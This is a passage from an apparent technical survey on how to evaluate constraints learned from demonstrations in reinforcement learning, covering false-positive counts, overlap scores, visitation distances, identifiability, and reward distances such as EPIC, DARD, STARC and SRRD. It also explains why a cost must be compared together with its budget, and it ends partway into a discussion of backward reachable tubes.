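Counting false positives requires a division between what is forbidden and what is permitted, which a soft constraint may not have. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) adapted the count to soft constraints, by which they mean penalties the agent should keep small, with no budget.

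Their method, MESC-IRL, learns a penalty $R$ for each transition from one state to another. It then converts the penalty into a probability that the transition is constrained:

$$\zeta=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{R-\sigma}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_N^2+\sigma_C^2}{2}},$$

where $\sigma_N$ and $\sigma_C$ are the standard deviations of the rewards without and with the learned penalties. A false positive is a transition with no true penalty whose predicted probability exceeds its true probability by more than a threshold $\chi$. With $\hat\zeta$ for the predicted probability and $\zeta^*$ for the true one, the score is

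$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{\big|\{x: c(x)=0\ \text{and}\ \hat\zeta(x)-\zeta^*(x)>\chi\}\big|}{\text{number of constraints}}.$$

A false negative is a transition with a real penalty whose probability the learner underestimates by more than $\chi$.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 in both worlds and $\chi$ is 0.2. A transition with no true penalty has a probability of 0.27. A learned penalty of 5 raises this to 0.38, which doesn't count as an error because the difference is smaller than $\chi$. A learned penalty of 20 raises it to 0.73, which is a false positive. A transition with a true penalty of 50 has a probability of 0.98. A learned penalty of 30 gives 0.88, which is also within $\chi$ even though the penalty is 40% too low, because the sigmoid flattens differences between large penalties. The measure therefore tests whether the learner found the constraint more than whether it estimated the penalty accurately.

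A false positive score depends on its denominator. In the 100-cell example, the 16 false positives give a score of 1.6 when divided by the 10 real constraints, 0.64 when divided by the 25 learned ones, and 0.18 when divided by the 90 safe cells. Only the last is the usual false positive rate.

Glazier and colleagues tested the method on random grid-worlds in which 10% of actions failed and six states carried a penalty of 50. Both kinds of error fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew, and the method rarely inferred constraints that did not exist when $\chi$ was 0.2. But raising $\chi$ can only reduce the two error counts, so results at different thresholds are not comparable.

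They also ran a test on Scobee and Sastry's grid, with hard constraints and no randomness. They treated a transition as forbidden when its probability was at least 0.6. MESC-IRL did better than Scobee and Sastry's method with few demonstrations and about as well with more.

### Overlap in the October 2026 mazes

Computing the overlap between a learned cost function and the true constraint requires a cutoff on the cost, but different methods produce costs on different scales. Zhang and colleagues, in their October 2026 work on learning constraints without unsafe data, therefore forbid the same share of cells for every method. They evaluate each learned cost on a 161 × 161 grid of positions in a maze and forbid the cells above the 85th percentile, about 15% of them.

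| Method | Mean overlap, four mazes | Disk maze | Obstacle maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-KKT | 0.707 | 0.815 | 0.590 |
| ICSDICE | 0.425 | 0.428 | 0.276 |
| SMODICE | 0.379 | – | – |

CF-KKT had the highest overlap in all four mazes. If the true region also covered 15% of a maze, an overlap of 0.707 would mean that the learned region included about 83% of the true region, and an overlap of 0.425 would mean about 60%.

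Using the same cutoff for every method makes the comparison fair, but it hides over-restrictive constraints, because only the top 15% of the maze is counted even for a learner whose own cutoff would forbid 60% of it. The score therefore measures whether the learner ranks dangerous places above safe ones, but doesn't test whether its own cutoff is right. Even a perfect ranking would score at most 0.67 if the true region covered only 10% of the maze.

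The true constraint depends only on position, but the learned one can also depend on speed. For example, it can forbid states from which a fast robot can no longer avoid a wall (part of the backward reachable tube). The overlap score doesn't cover those states because the test uses zero velocity at every position.

Higher overlap didn't reliably mean fewer violations. CF-KKT's overlap was highest in the disk maze, where the robot following its plan spent 8.0% of its steps inside the obstacle, compared with none for a planner given the true obstacle. In the obstacle maze, where CF-KKT's overlap was lowest, the figures were 4.2% and 1.8%. A possible reason is that short routes run along the edge of a forbidden region, where even a small error in the boundary lets the robot in.

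When the shape of the constraint is known, Zhang and colleagues compare the estimated parameter with the true one. This shows whether the estimate is too high or too low, which a squared error would not. In one example, an ant robot must not go below −3. Their method for known shapes estimated the boundary at −2.05, and ICSDICE estimated it at −3.99. The errors are almost the same size, but the first estimate forbids some safe ground, while the second permits some dangerous ground. The size of an error also depends on how the parameter is written. For a swimming robot that must avoid a sphere, the estimate of the squared radius was 0.0484 instead of 0.04, which is an error of 21% in the squared radius but only 10% in the radius.

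For neural constraints on the five simulated robots, the main results include only violations and task reward. The robots have between 11 and 27 state variables. Even with ten values per variable, a full grid for the robot with the fewest variables would need $10^{11}$ cells, which is impractical. However, Zhang and colleagues use the true constraint to check the simulated trajectories that serve as examples of forbidden behaviour. They measure the share of these trajectories that contain at least one truly forbidden state, and the share of all states in them that are forbidden. Both are forms of precision, but they evaluate the training examples rather than the finished constraint.

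### Comparing where the agent and the expert go

Gaurav and colleagues' other measure, normalized accrual dissimilarity, compares behaviour. They train a policy with the learned constraint and calculate the share of its visits that fall in each grid cell, then do the same for the expert's demonstrations. The score is the Wasserstein distance between these two distributions, which is the least total work needed to turn one into the other. Work here is the share of visits moved times the distance moved.

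For positions on a line, with cells one unit apart, the distance is

$$W=\sum_i \big|F_\pi(i)-F_E(i)\big|,$$

where $F_\pi(i)$ and $F_E(i)$ are the shares of visits by the agent and the expert to cell $i$ or any cell before it. Suppose the expert divides its time equally between cells 3 and 4. An agent that divides its time between cells 3 and 5 has a distance of 0.5, because half the visits must move by one cell. An agent that uses cells 3 and 9 has a distance of 2.5.

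The distance does not account for which cells are dangerous. If cell 5 is a cliff edge and cell 9 is a safe place the expert had no reason to visit, the agent with the smaller distance falls off the cliff and the other agent does not.

The table gives the constraint error and then the visitation distance, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better for both. The distances aren't comparable between tasks, because the grids differ.

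| Task | GAIL-Constraint | ICRL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world A | 0.31; 1.76 | 0.11; 1.73 | 0.08; 0.36 |
| Grid-world B | 0.25; 1.29 | 0.21; 2.15 | 0.04; 1.26 |
| Cart-pole, move right | 0.12; 1.80 | 0.21; 12.32 | 0.02; 1.63 |
| Cart-pole, middle | 0.25; 7.23 | 0.27; 13.21 | 0.08; 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.17; 8.02 | 0.41; 9.50 | 0.07; 6.84 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.20; 14.38 | 0.35; 7.50 | 0.05; 10.16 |

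The same method scores best on both measures in five of the six tasks, but its lead can be much larger on one measure than on the other. In grid-world B, ICL's constraint error was about a sixth of GAIL-Constraint's, but their visitation distances were almost the same.

On the half-cheetah, ICRL had the lowest visitation distance, although its constraint error was seven times ICL's. Gaurav and colleagues explain that ICRL's policy spent more time well to the right of the boundary. They add that a better training algorithm might have found a better policy for ICL's constraint. The distances also varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 5.0 for ICRL and 7.5 for ICL, so five runs aren't enough to tell which method was closer to the expert.

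The measures also moved in opposite directions when the researchers added randomness to grid-world A. With a 10% chance of slipping in a random direction, ICL's constraint error fell from 0.08 to 0.02, while its visitation distance rose from 0.36 to 0.45. The researchers attribute the lower error to wider exploration, through which the learner found more states to avoid. At a 50% chance of slipping, the constraint error returned to 0.08, but the visitation distance rose to 1.29, more than three times its value without slipping.

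### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

All the direct measures compare the learned constraint with the true one, but the demonstrations may not contain enough information to find the true constraint. This is called the identifiability problem. In their survey, Liu and colleagues illustrate it with an expert who takes a detour around the middle of a map. A barrier across the middle explains the detour, but the same barrier with forbidden strips added elsewhere, away from the expert's path, explains it equally well.

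Many different constraints can explain the same expert route. Suppose the expert visits 20 cells of the 100-cell grid, and forbidding 4 particular cells is enough to make its route the best available. The learner could also forbid any combination of the other 76 unvisited cells, and the expert's route would remain the best because this only removes alternatives. This gives $2^{76}$, or about $7.6\times10^{22}$, possible constraints.

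With a soft constraint, the learned safety cost can be just a scaled copy of the reward function. Gaurav and colleagues use this fact in their convergence proof. Suppose rewards are non-negative, the expert earns 50 and the budget is 25. If the cost of each step is half its reward, the expert's total cost is exactly 25, and any policy that earns more than the expert goes over budget. This constraint makes the expert's behaviour optimal but contains no information about hazards.

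A disagreement with the true constraint is still an error, because a missed hazard is just as dangerous to the robot whether or not the data could have revealed it. But the learning method isn't necessarily at fault, since these demonstrations don't show whether a cell is forbidden if the expert had no reason to enter it.

### Small constraints and cautious ones

One approach is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations, and most ICRL methods penalize restrictions for this reason. The opposite approach is to treat everything not demonstrated as unsafe, which Liu and colleagues call a trivial solution.

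In the 100-cell example, suppose the 4 cells that explain the expert's route are all among the 10 that are truly forbidden.

| Response | Cells forbidden | Precision | Recall | Overlap | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest constraint | 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Everything undemonstrated | 80 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.70 |

The smallest constraint scores better on every metric except recall, but it permits six hazards. That may do no harm while the robot repeats the same task, because no better route runs through those six cells. The cautious constraint permits no hazards, provided the expert was safe, but it also forbids 70 safe cells. More varied demonstrations would reduce that number. If the expert had visited 60 cells, the cautious constraint would forbid 40 cells in total, and its precision would double to 0.25.

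The smallest constraint may not be unique. Suppose a shortcut runs through a corridor of three cells and only the middle one is dangerous. Forbidding any one of the three closes the shortcut, so the three possible constraints are equally small and produce the same behaviour, but two of them have no overlap with the true constraint.

### Estimating the whole set of feasible costs

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) estimates a set of cost functions instead of picking one. A cost function is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it. The paper's feasible cost set keeps only the feasible functions that mark the fewest state-action pairs as violations, so it includes the preference for small constraints.

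Whether a cost function is feasible depends on the reward advantage, which is the extra total reward the agent would get by taking an action now and then following the expert, rather than following the expert from the start. Suppose the expert turns left at a junction and earns 6 from there. Turning right would earn 8 and turning back would earn 5, so their reward advantages are +2 and −1. Under a hard constraint, every feasible cost function assigns zero to turning left, a positive number to turning right and zero to turning back. The expert gave up reward by not turning right, so a constraint must forbid it. Turning back gets zero even though it may also be dangerous, because the expert had no reason to do it anyway.

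The theory covers finite sets of states and actions with a known reward. It requires either a hard constraint or an expert that always chooses the same action in a given state. The learner also receives the expert's choice in every state it visits, which is more information than a fixed set of recordings provides.

The learner estimates how actions change the state and what the expert does, and errors in either estimate affect the estimated costs. Yue and colleagues compare the estimated set of cost functions with the exact set. Every cost function in the exact set must have a close match in the estimated set (completeness), and every one in the estimated set must have a close match in the exact set (accuracy). Two cost functions match closely if they give nearly the same total future cost under an optimal policy, from every state and action.

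Completeness and accuracy correspond to recall and precision for sets. Suppose costs can be as high as 1. If the learner misses the prohibition on turning right, completeness fails because the exact set includes a cost of 1 there and the estimated set has no close match. If the learner wrongly forbids turning back, accuracy fails because the estimated set includes a cost of 1 where every exact cost is 0.

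They also bound the error in the cost of each state-action pair after $N$ visits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(36\,SA\,N^2/\delta)}{2N}},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\gamma C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{(3+\gamma)R_{\max}}{A_{\min}}+1-\gamma\right).$$

$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $C_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the largest possible cost and reward per step. $A_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero absolute reward advantage. A small $A_{\min}$ makes the bound large, so constraints are hardest to infer when the expert gives up very little reward to obey them.

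The bound shows how the error shrinks with more data, but it is far too loose to certify a learned constraint in practice. In a problem with 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, costs and rewards of at most 1, and a smallest advantage of 0.1, each state-action pair would need about 320 million visits before the bound at 95% confidence fell below 1, the largest possible error.

In experiments on four small grid-worlds, Yue and colleagues compared six ways of exploring. Their method PCSE, which concentrates on policies that could still be optimal, needed the fewest samples. They scored the learned constraint with a weighted version of overlap, and in two of the four worlds the score levelled off below 1, even though the learned policies approached the expert's performance. The missing cells were forbidden ones that did not affect the expert's best route, so a method that looks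 for the smallest constraint leaves them out.

The experimenter can separate these cells from real failures by checking which forbidden cells would have offered more reward than the expert's route. In the 100-cell example, the smallest constraint includes all 4 of those cells, so its recall is 1 over them and 0.40 over all 10 forbidden cells. The demonstrations gave no evidence about the other 6, and a robot with a new goal might drive into them.

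## Distances between cost functions

Squared error on a grid penalises a learner for doubling both the budget and every cost, even though the constraint stays the same. A more useful distance would be zero in that case and grow only as the learned and true cost functions lead to different behaviour.

Researchers have developed such distances for reward functions. They only partly suit costs, because a cost comes with a budget and a reward doesn't.

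### When two rewards are equivalent

Two kinds of change to a reward function never affect which policy is best. Rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, so every policy's return grows in proportion and the ranking stays the same. Potential shaping gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

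$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Designers use shaping to speed up learning, for example by giving an agent a small bonus for each step towards a distant goal. Over a long episode the added terms cancel, because the amount added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, the negative potential of the starting state, which does not depend on the policy.

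Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an agent starts in a state with potential 10. It can cross a lower bridge with potential 20 or an upper bridge with potential 0, and the goal has potential 0. Taking the lower bridge adds $0.9\times20-10=8$ on the first step and −20 on the second, or −18 after discounting. Taking the upper bridge adds −10 and then 0. The discounted totals for both routes change by −10, so their ranking stays the same.

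In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that any other added term will change the optimal policies for some reward and some environment. (Adding the same constant to every reward counts as shaping with a constant potential.)

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both changes, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It starts by converting each reward to a standard form without shaping:

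$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The average is over states $S$ and $S'$ and an action $A$, all drawn independently. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. In the bridge example, with all four states equally likely, the shaping term of 8 for stepping onto the lower bridge becomes $8-11.925+3.25+0.675=0$.

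EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant does not change this distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that a trained policy would not reveal. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grid-worlds, two rewards have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one reward makes it take a detour away from a cliff and the other doesn't. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

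They also prove a bound on the loss from optimising the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $G_A$ is the return under $R_A$, then

$$G_A(\pi_A)-G_A(\pi_B)\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the rewards, and $K$ is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound implies that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, even in an environment the evaluator has never tried. But the bound is too loose to use as an estimate. With nine states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of 1 or −1, uniform coverage guarantees only that $K$ is at most 324. The largest possible loss is 200, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.0004.

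In practice, much larger distances still predicted performance. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in a maze with several methods, trained a new policy on each reward, and scored the policies with the true reward. They repeated the training in a maze with the wall moved. The distances below use transitions from an agent acting at random.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
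|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The researchers designed the Mirage reward to be a small distance from the true reward but lead to a different policy. It equals the true reward everywhere except at a remote spot, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. An agent acting at random rarely reaches that spot, so the distance computed from random transitions is only 0.02, yet a policy trained on Mirage goes straight there. The distance is even smaller with expert transitions, but rises to 0.40 with a mixture of random and expert transitions. Similarly, a learned cost function that missed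 a hazard away from the expert's route would have a small distance from the true cost when computed from expert transitions.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

Because EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, it needs reward values for transitions that can't happen, such as jumping from one bridge to the other. Gleave and colleagues do this deliberately, since a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a neural network isn't trained on impossible transitions, so its outputs for them are arbitrary.

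Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), changes only the averages:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state the agent can reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one it can reach from $s'$. A known or learned model of the environment supplies both. The final correlation step is the same as in EPIC.

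Wulfe and colleagues tested the objection with a reward that matched the true reward, apart from shaping, on every possible transition and returned random noise on impossible ones. In a task where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD, and a policy trained on it did well. On a robot-arm task, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order, with a distance of 0.18 for a reward whose policy earned 82 and 0.17 for one whose policy earned 33. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.05 and 0.06 barely reflected how much worse the second policy was.

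DARD has no proven bound on the loss. It assumes that the dynamics stay the same, and it is sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, as when a robot moves in tiny steps towards a goal. It can still include impossible transitions, because the agent may be unable to move from $S'$ to $S''$.

### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that this last problem can make DARD misleading. In an environment that always cycles through the same three states, it defines two rewards that are zero for every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies are equally good under both rewards, but the DARD distance between the rewards is positive.

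STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances built in three steps. It removes the differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, divides each reward by its size, and measures the distance between the results. One way to do the first step is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the next state after taking action $a$ in $s$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected future reward from $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, which can simply act at random. Shaping changes $V^\pi(s)$ by exactly $-\Phi(s)$, so it cancels. Averaging over the next state removes another irrelevant difference. If an action leads left or right with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 for the two outcomes are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 1.

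A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss. If the learned reward $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $J_1$ is the expected return under the true reward and $U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that for some pair of policies, following $R_2$ really does lose a large share of the achievable return. EPIC has neither property. Its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when all policies earn about the same, and it can be positive for rewards that rank policies identically.

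Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. The correlation also depended on how they measured a reward's size and the final distance. One combination of measures raised STARC's correlation to 0.87, while another lowered EPIC's to 0.05.

STARC is harder to estimate in larger environments. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. A reward with a second, less valuable target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38, and the exact opposite of the original reward 1.71. The estimates are in the right order, but their sizes mean little on their own because sampling noise always inflates them. An evaluator could estimate this noise by first comparing the true reward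 with a shaped copy of itself.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC requires computing value functions, which can take as long as the policy training these distances are meant to avoid. The objection is fair, but it concerns computing time rather than accuracy. Evaluating one fixed policy is also usually easier than finding the best one, and Skalse and colleagues can do it using only samples from the environment.

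### Sparse transitions

Nyanhongo and colleagues deal with a different practical problem, which is that a dataset usually contains only a small share of all transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them.

If an evaluator has reward values only for the recorded transitions, EPIC's averages are unreliable and some of the shaping remains. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with eight states and randomly generated shaping. EPIC's standard form should give a chosen transition the same value every time, and it did when all transitions were present. The value's standard deviation across 1,000 trials was 2.8 when about a third of the transitions were missing and 7.4 when 77% were missing.

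SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) averages over states that follow each other in the data. The shaping terms no longer all cancel, because the states that follow $s$ and $s'$ can have different average potentials. SRRD therefore adds four more averages, over states one step later, to cancel the remaining shaping terms. It then uses the same correlation step as EPIC.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the remaining shaping, relative to the largest value the standard form could take. The limits are $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC, where $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ is the largest reward. These limits support SRRD less than they seem to, because the relative error divides by the number of terms in the formula (eight for SRRD and four for DARD), so the extra terms alone would halve the limit.

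The experiments are more convincing. On 20 × 20 grids, the researchers compared samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD approached zero with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation that ignored shaping. In another test, the researchers used each distance to identify which agent had produced a reward function, across 28 combinations of task and reward type. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24.

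### Why a cost needs its budget

All four distances accept any function of states and actions, so they could be applied to cost functions unchanged. A small STARC distance would then mean that the learned cost ranks policies from safest to most dangerous in nearly the right order. But whether a policy satisfies a constraint also depends on where the budget falls in that order. The following derivation is not from a published paper and uses only the definitions above, with $J_c(\pi)$ as the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$.

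EPIC distance ignores rescaling, but rescaling can change whether a policy is within budget. Suppose a policy has a true cost of 20 and the budget is 25. If the learned cost function doubles every cost, its EPIC distance from the true one is zero, but the policy's learned cost is 40, which is over budget. The rescaling is harmless only if the budget doubles too.

Shaping a cost function with potential $\Phi$ changes every policy's expected discounted cost by the same amount:

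$$J_{c'}(\pi)=J_c(\pi)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

This doesn't matter for a reward, because only the ranking of policies counts, but for a cost it moves every policy closer to the budget or further from it. The table shows the effect of both changes on the fast, moderate and cautious policies from earlier, which have returns of 90, 70 and 50. The shaped cost uses a potential of 20 in the starting state.

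| Cost function | Budget | Fast | Moderate | Cautious | Best permitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 25 | 40 | 20 | 5 | Moderate |
| Doubled | 25 | 80 | 40 | 10 | Cautious |
| Doubled | 50 | 80 | 40 | 10 | Moderate |
| Shaped | 25 | 20 | 0 | −15 | Fast |
| Shaped | 5 | 20 | 0 | −15 | Moderate |

Every cost function in the table has an EPIC distance of zero from the true one. With the budget left at 25, however, the doubled cost makes the agent needlessly cautious and the shaped cost lets it choose a policy with a true cost of 40. (The negative total breaks the usual rule that costs can't be negative. A negative potential would avoid this and make the constraint stricter instead.)

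In an extreme case, one learned cost is 0 everywhere and another is 1 everywhere. With a budget of 25 and a discount factor of 0.99, every policy is feasible under the first, but none is under the second, where every policy has a discounted cost of 100. Their STARC distance is still zero, because each function assigns the same total cost to every policy. EPIC can't be computed, because correlation with a constant is undefined.

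Building the budget into the cost function does not help either. Subtracting $(1-\gamma)d$ from the cost of each step makes the budget zero, but all four distances are designed to ignore a constant shift like this.

The two changes together give the rule for when a cost $c$ with budget $d$ is equivalent to another pair. For any $\lambda>0$ and any bounded potential $\Phi$,

$$(c,\ d)\quad\text{and}\quad\big(\lambda c+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),\ \ \lambda d-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]\big)$$

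permit exactly the same policies. So the object to compare is the pair of cost and budget, or equivalently the set of policies that the pair permits.

The shaping part of this rule applies only to expected discounted cost. For the undiscounted costs in most results tables, shaping an episode of $T$ steps adds $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the state where the episode ends, so no single change to the budget can correct for it. A single change also fails when the limit applies to every episode and episodes start in different states, because each starting state needs its own correction.

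Anwar and colleagues point out that under a hard constraint, where the budget is zero, all that matters is which state-action pairs have a non-zero cost. Doubling the cost everywhere therefore changes nothing, and neither does raising it in just one forbidden cell, but the second change can produce a large EPIC distance. Suppose a grid has 100 cells, ten of them forbidden, and the coverage distribution enters every cell equally often. If one forbidden cell costs 100 and the other nine cost 1, the constraint is identical to one where all ten cost 1, yet the EPIC distance between them is 0.58. A learned constraint that misses one of the ten cells and forbids 16 safe ones, with a cost of 1 in each cell it forbids, is closer to the constraint where all ten cost 1, at a distance of 0.50.

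### Published distances and identifiability results

No published distance between learned constraints appears to treat equivalent pairs of cost and budget as the same. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) uses a distance between whole constrained decision problems, defined as the largest difference in reward, cost, starting states or dynamics. This distance is suited to judging whether a policy from one task will be safe in a similar one. But it treats costs of 0.4 and 0.8 as 0.4 apart, even when both permit the same policies.

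*Distances on Constraint Systems and Linear Independence Constraint Qualification Radii* (2026) defines a distance between constraint systems in mathematical optimisation. It writes each inequality constraint as a function that must not exceed zero, so any budget is part of the function. To compare two systems, it pairs their constraints to minimise the total difference. This would be useful for a learner that infers several constraints, such as a speed limit and a minimum gap, in no particular order. However, rescaling a constraint changes the distance.

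Some work on learning constraints already treats the cost and the budget together. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* assumes both are unknown and evaluates the result by finding the best permitted policy for a new reward. Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget beforehand, which still leaves any shaping that the budget doesn't account for.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state and action. A policy's expected cost is a weighted sum of these shares, so a constraint cuts the set of possible occupancy measures along a straight boundary. The cost function sets the boundary's direction and the budget sets its position. STARC in effect measures the angle between two cost functions,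 so it can't detect a change in the budget.

When a known constraint limits what an expert does, many rewards that aren't related by shaping explain its behaviour equally well. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, gets a bonus for varying them, and may take the second at most 75% of the time. If the second action is worth 2 more than the first, the agent would take it 88% of the time without the limit, so with the limit it takes it exactly 75% of the time. It would do the same if the second action were worth 20 more, or anything above about 1.1 more. These rewards can lead to different behaviour once the limit changes.

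They also prove that, under a bonus of this kind, learned rewards are guaranteed to produce the same behaviour as the true reward at every budget and under slightly different dynamics only if they match it up to an added constant. Shaping can change behaviour here because their rewards depend only on the current state and action, so the shaping term has to use the average potential of the next state, which changes with the dynamics. The same applies to a cost function $c(s,a)$, so two pairs that are equivalent for one robot may not be equivalent for another.

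### Comparing what two pairs permit

For a fixed environment, an evaluator could compare permitted policies directly. One measure, again not from the literature, is the worst true cost that the learned pair $(\hat c,\hat d)$ allows, minus the true budget:

$$E=\max_{\pi:\,J_{\hat c}(\pi)\le\hat d}\ J_c(\pi)\;-\;d.$$

This is a constrained decision problem with the true cost in place of the reward. Standard optimisation software can solve it exactly in a small environment, and a safe reinforcement learning algorithm can approximate the solution in a larger one. The result is the same for every equivalent version of the learned pair and is measured in the units of the true cost.

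In the table above, the shaped cost with a budget of 25 permits any policy with a true cost of up to 45, so $E$ can be as high as 20. The doubled cost with the same budget permits true costs only up to 12.5. This constraint is safe but over-restrictive, and $E$ doesn't measure how much reward is lost as a result. To measure that loss, the evaluator can compare the best return under the true constraint with the best return under both constraints together, which here are 70 and 50.

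$E$ is pessimistic because it assumes a policy that incurs as much true cost as the learned constraint allows. A missed hazard that no task leads to would count as much as one on the way to the goal. An evaluator who knows the likely tasks could instead train a policy for each under the learned constraint and report the largest true cost among them, but errors of the training algorithm would then affect the result again.

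## Learned constraints under different dynamics

Two cars approach the same wall at 20 m/s. One can brake at 8 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s². A car with speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, so the first car needs 25 m and the second needs 50 m. At 40 m from the wall, only the first car can still stop.

The failure set contains the states in which the failure has already happened, which here means touching the wall. It is the same for both cars. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which a given car can no longer be sure of avoiding the wall. It therefore depends on the car's dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state. For a failure set $F$,

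$$\mathrm{BRT}(F)=\{s:\ \text{whatever the policy, some disturbance leads from } s \text{ into } F\}.$$

A disturbance is anything the driver doesn't control. If ice could cut the strong car's braking to 5 m/s², its tube at 20 m/s would extend 40 m from the wall instead of 25 m. Without disturbances, the distances are as follows.

| Speed | Strong car's tube | Weak car's tube |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m |
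| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

Control engineers compute tubes with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which finds how close the system would come to failure from each state under the best control and the worst disturbance. For a car at distance $x$ from the wall and speed $v$, with no disturbance, this margin is $x-v^2/2b$, and the car is in the tube if the margin is negative. At 40 m and 20 m/s, the margin is 15 m for the strong car and −10 m for the weak one.

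### Why demonstrations fit both sets

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues argue that constraint learning returns the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which no policy can guarantee avoiding failure. They assume an expert who never enters the failure set, and who therefore never enters the tube either. Forbidding the whole tube rules out no safe policy, so the best policy is the same whether the constraint covers the tube or only the failure set. For example, a driver who must not hit a wall already has to brake before coming within stopping distance of it, so a rule against coming that close would not change how they drive.

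Stocking, McPherson and colleagues had already used this fact to simulate experts in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021). They overrode an expert's controls only at the edge of the tube, which they note eliminates no previously feasible trajectory.

So far, the argument shows only that safe demonstrations fit both sets. To show that the learner picks the larger one, Qadri and colleagues analyse a particular learner. It trains a policy with no constraint, then trains a classifier to distinguish that policy's states from the expert's. The ideal classifier outputs

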